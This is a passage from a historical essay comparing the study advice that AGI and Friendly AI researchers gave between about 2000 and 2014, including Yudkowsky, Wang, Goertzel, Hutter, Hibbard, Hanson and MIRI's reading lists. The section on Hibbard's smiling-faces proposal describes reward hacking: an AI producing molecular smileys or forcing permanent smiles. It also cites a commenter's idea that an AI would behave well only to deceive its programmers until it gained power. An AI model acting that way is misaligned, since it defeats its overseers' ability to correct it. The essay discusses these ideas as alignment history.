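2. The AI should consist of explicitly Bayesian parts, with stored probabilities and code that revises them by the theorem.

Yudkowsky plainly believed that AI designers should apply Bayesian reasoning to their own thinking. *An Intuitive Explanation* teaches people to correct their judgement, and *My Bayesian Enlightenment* is about how a designer should choose between ideas. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he treats speaking "fluent Bayesian" as a sign that someone might be up to the job.

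There is much less support for the second. Some comes from his enthusiasm for Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who built programs that reason with explicit probabilities, and from his plan to extend probability theory to self-modifying minds. But in "Searching for Bayes-Structure" he expected the Bayesian part of a mind to be buried under all kinds of machinery that looks like something else. When Horgan asked about the theory that the brain is Bayesian, Yudkowsky's guess about whether it is literally a Bayesian engine was "Heck, no." He compared the question to asking whether a Honda Accord runs on a Carnot engine, the idealised heat engine of physics textbooks. The same laws govern both, but the car doesn't contain a Carnot engine.

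Deep learning therefore conflicts more with the first claim, or at least with how strictly Yudkowsky applied it, than with the second. If designers may build only what they understand so well that they couldn't have done it any other way, they can't train a large network and see what it learns. However, he meant this requirement as a condition for building a Friendly AI and surviving. He worried that many ordinary researchers might produce an AI without meeting it, by sharing their lucky successes.

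### Physics as an example of understanding

Jaynes was a professor of physics, and his attitude to explanation seems to have appealed to Yudkowsky as much as his mathematics did. According to the blog post *Jaynes and Bayes* (2008), Jaynes began as a student of Robert Oppenheimer and followed him from Berkeley to Princeton. He then changed supervisors because Oppenheimer was attached to the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Jaynes considered logically incomplete.

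In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes also gave the name "mind projection fallacy" to a mistake he found in every field that uses probability. The mistake is to treat a probability as a physical property of things when it describes what somebody knows about them. If a coin has landed but a hand still covers it, the coin is already heads or tails, and a probability of one half describes only what the observer knows. Yudkowsky adopted the idea, which is also useful outside probability. For example, an AI researcher who does not understand intelligence may wrongly conclude that intelligence itself is mysterious.

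Yudkowsky spent much of the spring of 2008 on physics. The LessWrong Wiki tags more than fifty of his posts from that year as part of a series on quantum mechanics, although some, such as "Faster Than Science" and "Einstein's Speed", are about how to think. He argued that the evidence already favoured the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. In his view, physicists who were waiting for a decisive experiment were following the customs of science rather than the rules of probability. For someone who wanted to build an AI, this was practice in rejecting statements that sound like explanations but explain nothing, and in learning as much as possible from the evidence already available.

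It also left out a large part of what physicists do. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a later essay by a departing member of the community, complains that Yudkowsky endorsed experiment in principle but neglected it when he wrote about quantum physics and AI. The essay argues that when you are very unsure of a probability, you should build models and test them instead of calculating more carefully. This criticism is fair. Einstein could get a long way by pure thought partly because other people had already done many experiments, and in 2008 nobody had comparable results about general intelligence.

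### Jaynes as a test of talent

Physics, or at least one physicist, also served as a standard for judging people. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky describes a man who was eager to work on Friendly AI. The man said that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have trouble finding anyone. Yudkowsky thought he had no chance. He judged the people at AGI conferences, with the exception of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, to be above-average scientists but below leading figures in mainstream AI such as John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, and Peter Norvig, the research director at Google. At the last AGI conference he had attended, Yudkowsky met one bright young man who was fluent in Bayesian reasoning and worked at a hedge fund.

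Yudkowsky thought self-selection explained who was working on general AI by 2008. In the 1950s, someone as able as McCarthy would take on the problem because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008, someone as able as Norvig knew what he could and couldn't do and chose other problems, which left general AI to people who didn't understand its difficulty. Yudkowsky counted his younger self among them. He said he had thought too highly of himself because he compared himself with the others in the field, when he should have been "reaching up toward E. T. Jaynes".

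Commenters challenged Yudkowsky. One, who signed himself "Ben G" and was presumably Goertzel, asked whether a "level" was supposed to measure IQ, achievements, or agreement with Yudkowsky's beliefs. Another responded to the story of the creationist AI researcher by pointing out that some major contributors to the theory of rationality, starting with Thomas Bayes, had held religious views. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wondered whether AGI researchers who built systems and experimented with them might succeed at something, even if they missed their stated goal. Yudkowsky answered that you can also learn something by taking apart an alarm clock, and that people who set out to build AGI shouldn't switch to an easier goal when they seem likely to fail.

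Aaronson was closer to right in this exchange, at least about building capable systems. Machine learning researchers have learned a great deal from systems that fell well short of general intelligence. A commenter called James also made a good guess when he predicted that AGI would come from many small improvements to services such as Google search, without any precise theory. Yudkowsky offered no evidence that fluency in Bayesian reasoning predicted success in AI, and could hardly have had any, because nobody had succeeded yet.

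### The reading list of 2007

By 2007 Yudkowsky's advice on what to read included:

- Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, for the laws themselves and as an example of what it looks like to know a subject exactly.
- Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, for how a computer can reason under uncertainty. AI researchers had been inventing special logics in which a program could withdraw a conclusion when it learned something new. Pearl did this with ordinary probability, by drawing a network of arrows from causes to effects. If rain and a sprinkler can each wet the grass, then P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) P(sprinkler) P(wet | rain, sprinkler). Wet grass makes rain more likely, and learning that the sprinkler was on makes it less likely again, without any special rule for changing one's mind. Yudkowsky had worked on the special logics himself, and said that this kind of precision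 saves people from wasting whole careers.
- The collections of research on heuristics and biases, *Judgment Under Uncertainty* and *Heuristics and Biases*, for the mistakes people reliably make. In one experiment from 1982, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a breakdown in diplomatic relations than a separate group gave to the breakdown alone, which can't be right. Yudkowsky got hold of the first book only because an acquaintance, Emil Gilliam, was so annoyed by his habit of reading only what was free online that he bought him a copy.
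- *The Adapted Mind*, a collection edited by Jerome Barkow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, for evolutionary psychology and the argument from evolved design.

Another of Yudkowsky's essays from this period, "Twelve Virtues of Rationality", lists the fields he thought most worth studying, in a passage quoted in *References & Resources for LessWrong*, a reading guide that a member of the site last updated in May 2011. Evolutionary psychology is still on the list, along with heuristics and biases, social psychology, probability theory and decision theory. Yudkowsky chose these fields to improve the reader's thinking, so it isn't surprising that programming and neural networks are missing. Physics is missing too, although he wrote a lot about it.

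### The case against neural networks

Yudkowsky had been arguing about neural networks for years. In September 1998 Emmanuel Charpentier told the Extropians list that artificial networks were so simple, but so effective at some tasks, that one could easily predict that memory, analogy, imagination and intuition would emerge. His prediction looks rather good today. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* by describing two camps. In classical AI, programs manipulate meaningful symbols by the rules of abstract thought. Connectionists, who favoured neural networks, held that nobody can program intelligence explicitly.

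Ten years later Yudkowsky attacked the division itself in his essay "Logical or Connectionist AI?". MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, dates the essay to 17 November 2008 and summarizes its argument as being that the two approaches are just two of many possible designs. Marvin Minsky had rejected both extremes long before. In *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*, he blamed scientific and engineering education for making people expect a simple, compact explanation of everything, including intelligence.

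Yudkowsky mainly criticized the popular argument that because logical AI had failed for decades, intelligence must not be logical, and researchers should turn to networks that work like the brain. He called this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, because the failed programs had also lacked lemon glazing, and that was no reason to add some. Failures also don't show which parts of a design are bad. An unplugged computer doesn't work, but that doesn't mean the next one shouldn't have a processor.

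Yudkowsky also objected to the comparison with the brain. A program that shares one feature with the brain won't necessarily share its intelligence, and a designer who doesn't know which features matter can only hope to have copied the right ones. Neural networks had gone thirty years without producing real AI. He said the only conclusion to draw from this was that people should stop calling them a revolutionary new idea.

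He had a lot of respect for the mathematics of neural networks. He explained backpropagation clearly and thought it contained much deeper ideas than the logic of "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal". He complained that the people who publicised neural networks had left the mathematics out and presented a method based on calculus as a rebellion against reason. He suggested that a neural network was easier to analyse than a logical program because more of the thinking happened inside the computer, where he could look at it. In a logical program, the person who typed in the symbols and knew what they meant did much of the work.

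One commenter thought Yudkowsky was too quick to put the division down to marketing. The commenter said that older AI researchers hadn't learned continuous mathematics and didn't want it in their papers, so the move to neural networks was a real cultural change. Another argued that even a network with many layers couldn't tell whether a picture showed one connected object or several, unless it had about as many layers as the picture had points. Yudkowsky, who said he was "no fan of neurons", found it plausible that networks would struggle with this, since they mostly detected local features.

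Yudkowsky's criticisms of the popular argument for neural networks were right, and still are, but they didn't show that its conclusion was false. A better argument was that gradient descent might find useful structure that nobody had designed or understood, and might find more of it with more data and faster computers. In 2008 the evidence for this was thin. Networks were good at tasks like reading handwritten digits, and few people expected them to lead to general intelligence soon. But Yudkowsky also had little reason to look for such evidence, because he wanted researchers to avoid methods that worked without anyone knowing why.

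He has since changed his mind about how easy neural networks are to analyse. The networks he wrote about in 2008 usually had three layers. In a 2023 TED talk, he described modern AI systems as giant, inscrutable matrices of numbers.

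## 2000 to 2010: what other AGI researchers told students to learn

Yudkowsky's advice is the best known from these years, but other people who hoped to build AGI wanted students to learn quite different things. They agreed on little except that mainstream AI had drifted away from the original problem. None of those whose advice is easiest to find told students to concentrate on neural networks.

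### Wang's twenty courses and Goertzel's six

The most detailed plan comes from Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and a contributor to the 2007 AGI book. His *Suggested Education for Future AGI Researchers* lists ten undergraduate courses, ten graduate courses and twenty seminar topics of about a month each, for a total of roughly 25 one-semester courses. Goertzel wrote *Sketch of an AGI Curriculum* because people kept asking him what to study first. He suggests six courses: the history of AI, AI methods, neuroscience and cognitive psychology, philosophy of mind, theories of AGI, and the future of AGI.

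Both men revised their pages long after 2010. Wang now assigns the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Goertzel recommends a book from 2017, so neither page shows exactly what a student would have read in 2008. Goertzel's core list has probably changed less than the 2017 book suggests, since every book he lists on AI methods, neuroscience, psychology and philosophy had come out in some edition by 2010. Wang's list can be checked against the course he taught at Peking University in spring 2012, which had fifteen lecture topics, including inference rules, measurements of uncertainty, and memory and control. One lecture title mentions learning, and none mentions neural networks.

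Here is a rough count of the current versions:

| Subject | Wang's 20 full courses | Goertzel's curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive linguistics | 7 | 1 course (7 books) |
| Philosophy | 2 | 1 course (9 books) |
| Logic and theories of reasoning | 3 | no course (2 books) |
| Mathematics | 2 | no course, no textbook |
| Programming and computer science | 4 | no course |
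| AI methods and machine learning | 2 | 1 course (8 books) |
| Neural networks | no course (part of 2 seminars) | no course (1 book) |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Decision theory could count as mathematics rather than reasoning, and Wang's textbook for "Perception and Action" is about robots. But by any reasonable count, psychology has the largest share of Wang's plan, and twice as many of Goertzel's books are about psychology or philosophy as about AI methods.

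Wang's two mathematics courses are discrete mathematics (the study of separate objects such as graphs and whole numbers) and probability with statistics. He lists no course in calculus, which gradient descent requires, or in linear algebra, which describes how a network's layers apply their weights. The current plan assigns a well-known 2015 review of deep learning, so a student who took only Wang's courses would read it without having studied either subject. Most computer science students take calculus anyway, and Wang may have assumed it.

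An omission means more in Wang's plan than in Goertzel's. Wang says that some of his crucial decisions were about what to leave out, and he warns that adding topics isn't always a good idea. Goertzel, by contrast, says that leaving a book off his list doesn't imply it is unimportant. He also had a doctorate in mathematics, so he may not have noticed how much of the subject he took for granted.

### Reasoning with too little knowledge

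Wang chose these subjects because of what he thought intelligence was. In a dialogue with Muehlhauser (2012), who was then running the Singularity Institute, he defined it as the ability to adapt to the environment "under insufficient knowledge and resources". A chess program has all the rules and can stop when its time is up, but a person deciding whether to trust a stranger doesn't know what evidence might turn up later and has other things to think about. Wang thought that any mind is normally short of knowledge and resources, and that a theory that assumed otherwise was not a theory of intelligence.

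His system, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), stores beliefs with two numbers instead of one. If w pieces of evidence bear on a statement and w⁺ of them support it, then

frequency = w⁺/w, and confidence = w/(w + k),

where k is a constant, usually 1. Suppose the system has seen ten swans, nine of them white. "Swans are white" gets a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91. After a thousand swans, 900 of them white, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence is 0.999, so a few black swans will hardly change it. A single probability of 0.9 would look the same in both cases. (A Bayesian can also represent the difference, by keeping a whole distribution over the possible proportions of white swans.)

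NARS also has to divide its time among many questions, working on each in small steps. Its next steps depend on what it has learned and what else it is doing, so it may handle the same question differently on another day. *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, a position paper by Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson from about 2014, concludes that AGI doesn't fit squarely within computer science. Computer science studies algorithms, which take the same steps whenever they get the same problem. In their view, a mind consists of small algorithms but isn't itself an algorithm.

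This explains the psychology courses, since human beings are the best-known example of reasoning under such limits. However, the three authors complain that cognitive scientists mostly describe what people do, while a designer needs to know which parts of human thinking *every* intelligent system should share, and why. They also disagree with the heuristics and biases research that Yudkowsky recommended. He usually saw departures from logic or probability theory as errors to correct. Wang and colleagues reply that those theories describe highly idealised situations, and that some so-called biases may be sensible for a mind short of time and information.

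Wang applied the same idea to safety. Muehlhauser wanted researchers to speed up work on AI safety and slow down work on capabilities. Wang answered that nobody could guarantee the safety of a system that has to act on insufficient knowledge, and that using logic or probability theory in the design wouldn't change this. Whether a machine will behave well in the world is an empirical question, which people can't settle by proving theorems within those theories. He also thought nobody was likely to learn how to make AGI safe without the right idea of how to build it.

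Wang was right that an AI has to cope with open-ended problems with limited resources, but that isn't a reason to prefer his particular logic. He and his co-authors wrote that treating learning as a repeatable procedure could never lead to the continuous, expanding learning seen in people. Large language models gained very broad abilities from such a procedure. But their weights usually stop changing after training, so part of the criticism still holds.

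### Many components in one mind

Goertzel defined intelligence more simply, as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and he expected no single technique to be enough. His Novamente system combined probabilistic reasoning, automated theorem proving, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and evolutionary programming, in which a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps the best and varies them. The components would share one store of knowledge, and Goertzel thought the hard part was adapting them to help one another.

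A person who wants to connect all these parts has to know something about each, so Goertzel's reading list has two books on evolutionary methods, one on robotics, one on theorem proving and two on language. He calls the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, "a narrow AI book" but excellent for what it is. He finds a textbook on cognitive psychology "a bit dry", but worth the effort for anyone who wants to build a human-like AGI. In *On Intelligence*, the inventor Jeff Hawkins explains the brain as a memory system that makes predictions, a view Goertzel thinks is very oversimplified but still worth knowing.

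Wang and Goertzel were fairly typical of the field. Wang's outline for a June 2007 talk in Shanghai, *Artificial General Intelligence: A Gentle Introduction*, describes thirteen active projects, mostly in their designers' own words. Many of the projects reasoned with hand-designed rules or symbols. Hugo de Garis's CAM-Brain used neural networks, but it evolved tens of thousands of small ones on special hardware for people to connect into a brain. Hawkins's company was copying the structure of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. None of the thirteen planned to train one large network by gradient descent on a large body of text or images.

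### Intelligence as compression

One of Wang's thirteen projects was AIXI, a mathematical theory of an ideal agent that nobody can build. Marcus Hutter had designed it by combining decision theory, which specifies how to act when you know how likely each outcome is, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which specifies how to predict when you don't know those probabilities.

Solomonoff's method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program of length n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so one that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The method's prediction is the weighted average of the predictions of all the programs that fit. This formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. AIXI uses the method to predict the results of each possible course of action, then picks the one with the highest expected reward.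 In his summary in the outline, Hutter acknowledges the "major drawback" that no computer can carry out the calculation. He also described a version with limits on time and program length, but it is still far too slow to use.

With his student Shane Legg (who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind), Hutter turned this into a definition of intelligence. For an agent π, they wrote

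Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, and simple environments count most.

In 2006 Hutter turned this idea into a contest, offering 50,000 euros in prizes for compressing 100 megabytes of text from Wikipedia. Compression measures prediction because a program that assigns the next symbol a probability p needs only about −log₂ p bits to record it. A "u" after "q" takes one bit if the program assigns it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if it assigns 1/8. To save many bits, a program has to model spelling, then grammar, and eventually some of what the text is about. The size of the decompression program counted too, so nobody could win by hiding the text inside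 it.

Hutter's work pointed students to algorithmic information theory (the study of shortest descriptions), probability, and decision theory. His rivals respected the mathematics even if they didn't adopt it. Goertzel calls Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* "a work of art" and recommends Legg's as shorter and easier. In June 2006 Yudkowsky wrote to several mailing lists that Hutter's was the only AI proposal precise enough that its author couldn't dodge criticism. He added that most AI academics had trouble understanding it.

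Hutter and Legg had the right measure, or close to it, since developers train language models by reducing the same −log p on enormous amounts of text. But nobody could learn from the theory how to find a good predictor. The contest discouraged the method that worked, because a large language model's weights take up far more space than the 100 megabytes of text. Somebody who had mastered algorithmic information theory in 2006 would have understood the goal very well but would still have needed to learn how to train a network.

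Hutter's later advice is much less theoretical. *Required Skills and Responsibilities for various AGI Job Roles*, a page on his website that dates from 2023 or later, covers research engineers, data scientists and systems architects, as well as product managers, lawyers and governance experts.

### Computing power and brain science

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, approached AGI through hardware. In the late 1990s he estimated the human brain's computing power from that of the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job engineers understood best. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take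 about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach this level in the 2020s.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument from the steady growth of computing power, and added that better brain scans would let researchers learn how the brain works and copy its methods. Bill Hibbard, who worked on scientific visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that Kurzweil expected intelligent machines in about thirty years. Hibbard thought this too optimistic and guessed about a hundred.

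Moravec and Kurzweil both thought AI was held back mostly by a lack of computing power. Neither wrote a curriculum, so their advice to students has to be inferred from views like this. Neuroscience also mattered to Kurzweil's case, as did nanotechnology in the longer run, since he imagined tiny robots travelling through the blood to every neuron. Wang's introduction to AGI lists Kurzweil's 2005 book among those that were "less technical but more influential".

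The hardware forecasts were good. A high-end graphics chip of the 2020s does more than 10¹⁴ operations a second, and Kurzweil's thirty years now looks much better than Hibbard's hundred. Detailed brain scans contributed far less. Moravec's calculation also couldn't show what to run on the hardware, or how much extra computing it would take to find out. It estimated what an adult brain does in a second, which leaves out training, and training a large model takes vastly more computing than running it.

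### Hibbard's smiling faces

Hibbard was unusual in proposing both a way to build AI and a way to make it safe. He thought fixed laws for robots would fail for the same reason that hand-written rules had failed to produce intelligence, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Biologists had convinced him that learning was essential to intelligence, and that learning needs values to reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. So people's safety would depend on choosing those values well. On his project's page, he says he looks for connections between neuroscience, which analyses how brains work, and computer science, which can build artificial solutions.

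His 2001 proposal had three steps:

1. Train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Build what they have learned into more intelligent machines as a fixed set of "emotions".
3. Let those machines learn how to behave, with human happiness as the reward and unhappiness as the punishment.

Hibbard saw that a machine maximising average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to care for each person, as a mother does for each of her children. He also thought it would be very dangerous to give machines any values that served their own interests.

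Yudkowsky objected on SL4 in May 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such an AI. In a 2006 draft chapter, he changed the example to a galaxy filled with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied on 5 June that a superintelligence would recognise faces better than people do, and "certainly" wouldn't be fooled by a tiny smiley. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) accused Yudkowsky of assuming an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

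The next day Yudkowsky answered that the AI's cleverness was irrelevant. If its code rewards whatever the trained recogniser counts as a smile, the AI will pursue that. It won't notice that the programmers meant something else and hand the code back for correction. During training it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody can mark them as wrong, and by the time it can make them, the programmers can no longer correct it.

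Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of the argument in *Magical Categories* (2008). He began with a story, which he said might not be true, about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The network classified all the researchers' photographs correctly, including ones not used in training, but did no better than chance on the army's. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

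He then counted the concepts a network could learn. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept such as "smile" divides these pictures into those that fit and those that don't, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Any realistic set of labelled examples fits an enormous number of them. Which one the network learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others, and it may not be the one the programmers had in mind.

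Yudkowsky also described what would happen if the AI learned exactly the right concept of a human smile. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire their faces into permanent smiles and make copies. One commenter thought the AI would behave well at the start mainly to deceive its programmers until it had that power, because a few real smiles are worth almost nothing compared with what it could get later.

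Hibbard had already revised his idea in 2004. He wanted the recogniser to keep learning rather than be fixed in advance, with the people it currently recognised confirming or correcting its judgements. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since the AI could then manufacture things that resembled people agreeing. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard admitted that his original idea had been wrong, but for another reason. An AI rewarded for human satisfaction would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Hutter and the philosopher Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and called the smiley-face argument "moot". But his error is very close to the one in Yudkowsky's example of the permanent smiles, so their views were by then closer than Hibbard suggested.

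Hibbard was right that a capable AI can tell a picture of a smiley from a person, and current models do it easily. But Yudkowsky was right that a system can tell them apart even if its training didn't reward the right thing. His smiley example was probably a poor one, because it made the problem look like a failure of image recognition. Hibbard's idea of learning what people like and then using it as a reward is now ordinary practice, in a much more modest form, in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

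Here too, the argument about safety depended on knowing some machine learning. A designer might learn from evolutionary psychology not to assume that an AI will share human common sense. The more precise point, that success on training examples does not guarantee success when conditions change, comes from statistics.

### Thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that one small AI project could improve itself quickly enough to overtake everyone else. He and Yudkowsky debated the question in November and December 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

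Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and eventually take over most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he assembled a skilled team to build them. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically more productive, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up.

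Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that besides a few key insights, good tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of people who build and use them. Later in the debate he defended Cyc, the long-running project in which Douglas Lenat's team typed in common knowledge one statement at a time and expected to need at least a million statements. Hanson thought a mind depended more on how much it knew than on a brilliant design.

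Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team was a poor comparison for a seed AI, because its tools didn't improve the brains of the people using them. Better tools could therefore do only a little to help the team make further improvements, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. He compared its arrival to that of human brains, which gave one species an enormous advantage over the rest.

If Hanson was right, no short list of subjects would prepare someone to build AGI, and a newcomer might do better to join a large effort and learn the details of one part. This resembles Corwin's case against the lone genius, but Hanson's argument is about knowledge as well as people. He was right about much of this. Modern systems needed a few important ideas, a huge number of engineering improvements, and more knowledge than Cyc ever had. But typing that knowledge in was the wrong way to get it, because a general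 learning method could extract it from text. On that point, Yudkowsky's belief in deep ideas holds up better than Hanson's defence of Cyc, although Yudkowsky was looking for a different idea.

### AI as an empirical science

In *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry* (2010), a LessWrong post, Daniel Burfoot observed that researchers in every branch of AI seemed to think progress in their own branch would lead to intelligence. Vision researchers wanted to start with vision, and roboticists wanted to start with robots. The same could be said of the AGI researchers. For example, all twenty of Wang's seminar topics include something he wrote.

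Burfoot thought AI researchers had learned the wrong things from neighbouring fields. He called the influence of computer science "a disastrous historical accident" and compared it to letting woodworking shape music because many instruments are made of wood. He thought physics should have been a good influence, but that AI researchers had copied its difficult mathematics and ignored its "obsession with reality". He wanted AI to become more like botany or cartography, whose practitioners go out and record what they find.

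Burfoot chose these fields because he thought human intelligence relies on a huge amount of learned detail and only a little deduction, unlike physics, where people make long deductions from a few simple laws. He thought people were bad at planning. In his view, they think of a plan, predict what would happen, and go ahead if the prediction looks good, so nearly all the skill is in prediction. He concluded that the scientific study of intelligence should be about learning to predict real data.

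The post promised a rigorous way to compare theories but didn't describe it. Burfoot explained it in a long manuscript the following year. Researchers would test whose theory could best compress a large shared dataset, such as photographs or text, counting the length of the theory as part of the compressed size. This is close to Hutter's contest, but Burfoot wanted it as a method for a whole science, in which a better theory of English, for example, would produce a shorter file.

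One commenter objected that "invent a plan" left much unexplained, since a person has to think of a good plan before predicting anything about it. Another argued, in a way Yudkowsky would have recognised from evolutionary psychology, that babies draw only some of the conclusions their experience would allow, and do so at similar ages, which suggests that they inherit a good deal of knowledge. A general learning method might therefore never reach human intelligence from the data alone. Others disliked the remark about woodworking and pointed out that computer science is hardly about computers.

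Of everyone here, Burfoot came closest to describing AI research a decade later, when researchers trained models on large collections of real data and scored their predictions. He had noticed that Google was improving its translations by feeding "massive quantities of data" to a learning algorithm. He was wrong about computer science, because handling that much data required a great deal of it. He also dismissed reinforcement learning as an old idea that would already have produced something amazing if it could. Within a few years, reinforcement learning and neural networks, which were even older, were both producing impressive results.

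| Author | Date of the advice | Disciplines | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2002 to 2007 | Evolutionary psychology, cognitive science, then probability theory | Designers must build the mind's machinery themselves and reason without fooling themselves |
| Wang | Approach stated by 2007; course list from 2016 or later | Logic, psychology, philosophy, computer science | A mind must adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources |
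| Goertzel | Approach stated by 2007; reading list from 2017 or later | AI methods, neuroscience, psychology, philosophy of mind | General intelligence needs many components that work together |
| Hutter and Legg | 2005 to 2007 | Algorithmic information theory, probability, decision theory | An ideal agent predicts with the simplest programs that fit and maximises reward |
| Moravec | Late 1990s | Computer hardware, robotics | Machines need about as much computing power as a brain |
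| Kurzweil | 2000 to 2005 | Computer hardware, neuroscience, nanotechnology | Fast computers and good brain scans will let people copy the brain's methods |
| Hibbard | 2001 | Neuroscience, reinforcement learning | Intelligence needs learning, and values guide what a machine learns |
| Hanson | 2008 | No single discipline | Good tools need thousands of small insights and a lot of knowledge |
| Burfoot | 2010 | Empirical science, machine learning, information theory | Intelligence is mostly prediction, which researchers can test on real data |

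## 2010 to 2024: Friendly AI as a mathematics problem

After abandoning his early theories, Yudkowsky had begun to look for a mathematical account of a mind that can reason about and rewrite itself. By 2010 some of his readers were working on the same problem. They studied idealised agents simple enough to prove theorems about, and asked how such an agent should make decisions and when it should trust a successor. The Singularity Institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, later called this work *agent foundations*. Psychology was little help, and newcomers now had to be comfortable with proofs.

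### Three reading lists

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong member who worked on decision theory, wrote one of the first reading lists for this kind of research, *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research* (2010). It recommends Yudkowsky's essays, some writing on decision theory and ten mathematics textbooks. Five of the textbooks are on logic and set theory, and the others are on algebra, topology and category theory (the study of structures that different branches of mathematics share). The list includes no books on psychology or AI.

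A commenter asked whether this mathematics had ever helped anyone with a practical AI problem, such as vision or language. Nesov answered that the main mystery was how to define an AI's goal, and that it was pointless to learn how to pursue a goal efficiently before you knew which one you wanted. He said studying mathematics had helped him think about more complicated constructions, but he couldn't promise it would lead to results. He added that "reading textbooks is something I know how to do", unlike making progress on Friendly AI. In November 2011 he added a note withdrawing his endorsement of the list's scope and emphasis, and of some of the books.

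In January 2013 Louie Helm, who worked for the institute, published a much longer list, *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*. It covers 22 subjects, with courses from four leading universities. Cognitive science comes first, followed by heuristics and biases, but evolutionary psychology is no longer included. Helm said in the comments that he would have recommended a lot more psychology and philosophy if most university courses weren't "so horribly wrong".

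Helm advised students to favor discrete mathematics over calculus "so you can understand computation and not just electricity". He argued that all of modern computation is discrete and that most engineers waste their time at university on ever higher forms of calculus. This was bad advice for anyone who would end up working on deep learning, because gradient descent is an application of calculus. His list did include linear algebra, which deep learning uses constantly. The surviving copy mentions deep learning once, as the last of four extra topics that readers might look into.

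Nate Soares, a programmer, followed Helm's list and credited it with starting him on the path to a research job at MIRI. In 2014 he replaced it with his own research guide. Helm had apparently included whatever seemed useful or somewhat relevant, whereas Soares wanted only what people needed to understand MIRI's current research. He kept set theory, logic, computability and probability, including Jaynes's book, and added papers on MIRI's own problems. He dropped machine learning, AI and most of the computing courses.

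| Subject | Nesov, 2010 | Helm, 2013 | Soares, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science, heuristics and biases | Only in Yudkowsky's essays | 2 courses | Only in Yudkowsky's essays |
| Logic and set theory | 5 books | 5 courses | Basic |
| Algebra, topology and category theory | 5 books | 1 course | Mostly optional |
| Probability | None | 3 courses | Basic |
| Discrete mathematics | None | 1 course | Optional |
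| Linear algebra | No separate book | 1 course | Optional |
| Calculus | None | None | None |
| Programming, algorithms and theory of computing | None | 7 courses | Computability basic, program verification optional |
| Machine learning and AI | None | 2 courses | None at first, later one optional textbook |
| Decision theory | A main topic | An extra topic | A main topic |

Some of Helm's readers wanted other changes. One thought researchers should study how the brain represents human values, since a Friendly AI would have to respect those values. Another suggested cryptography, because it shows how far people have got in proving systems secure after thousands of mathematician-years of work. The example was also a warning, because cryptographers know much more precisely what they want to prove than Friendly AI researchers did.

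### Hiring mathematicians

In the discussion of Helm's list, Muehlhauser explained that Friendly AI mostly meant turning philosophical problems into mathematical ones and then solving them. He gave the example of Claude Shannon, who had turned vague ideas about information into a mathematical theory. "So we're not (at this stage) looking to hire great programmers," he wrote. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had told SL4 that the institute needed great programmers. *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, a recruiting proposal from 2012, argued for seeking out young mathematicians and computer scientists because they were more open to radical ideas, had less invested in their careers, and were better at inventing new mathematics.

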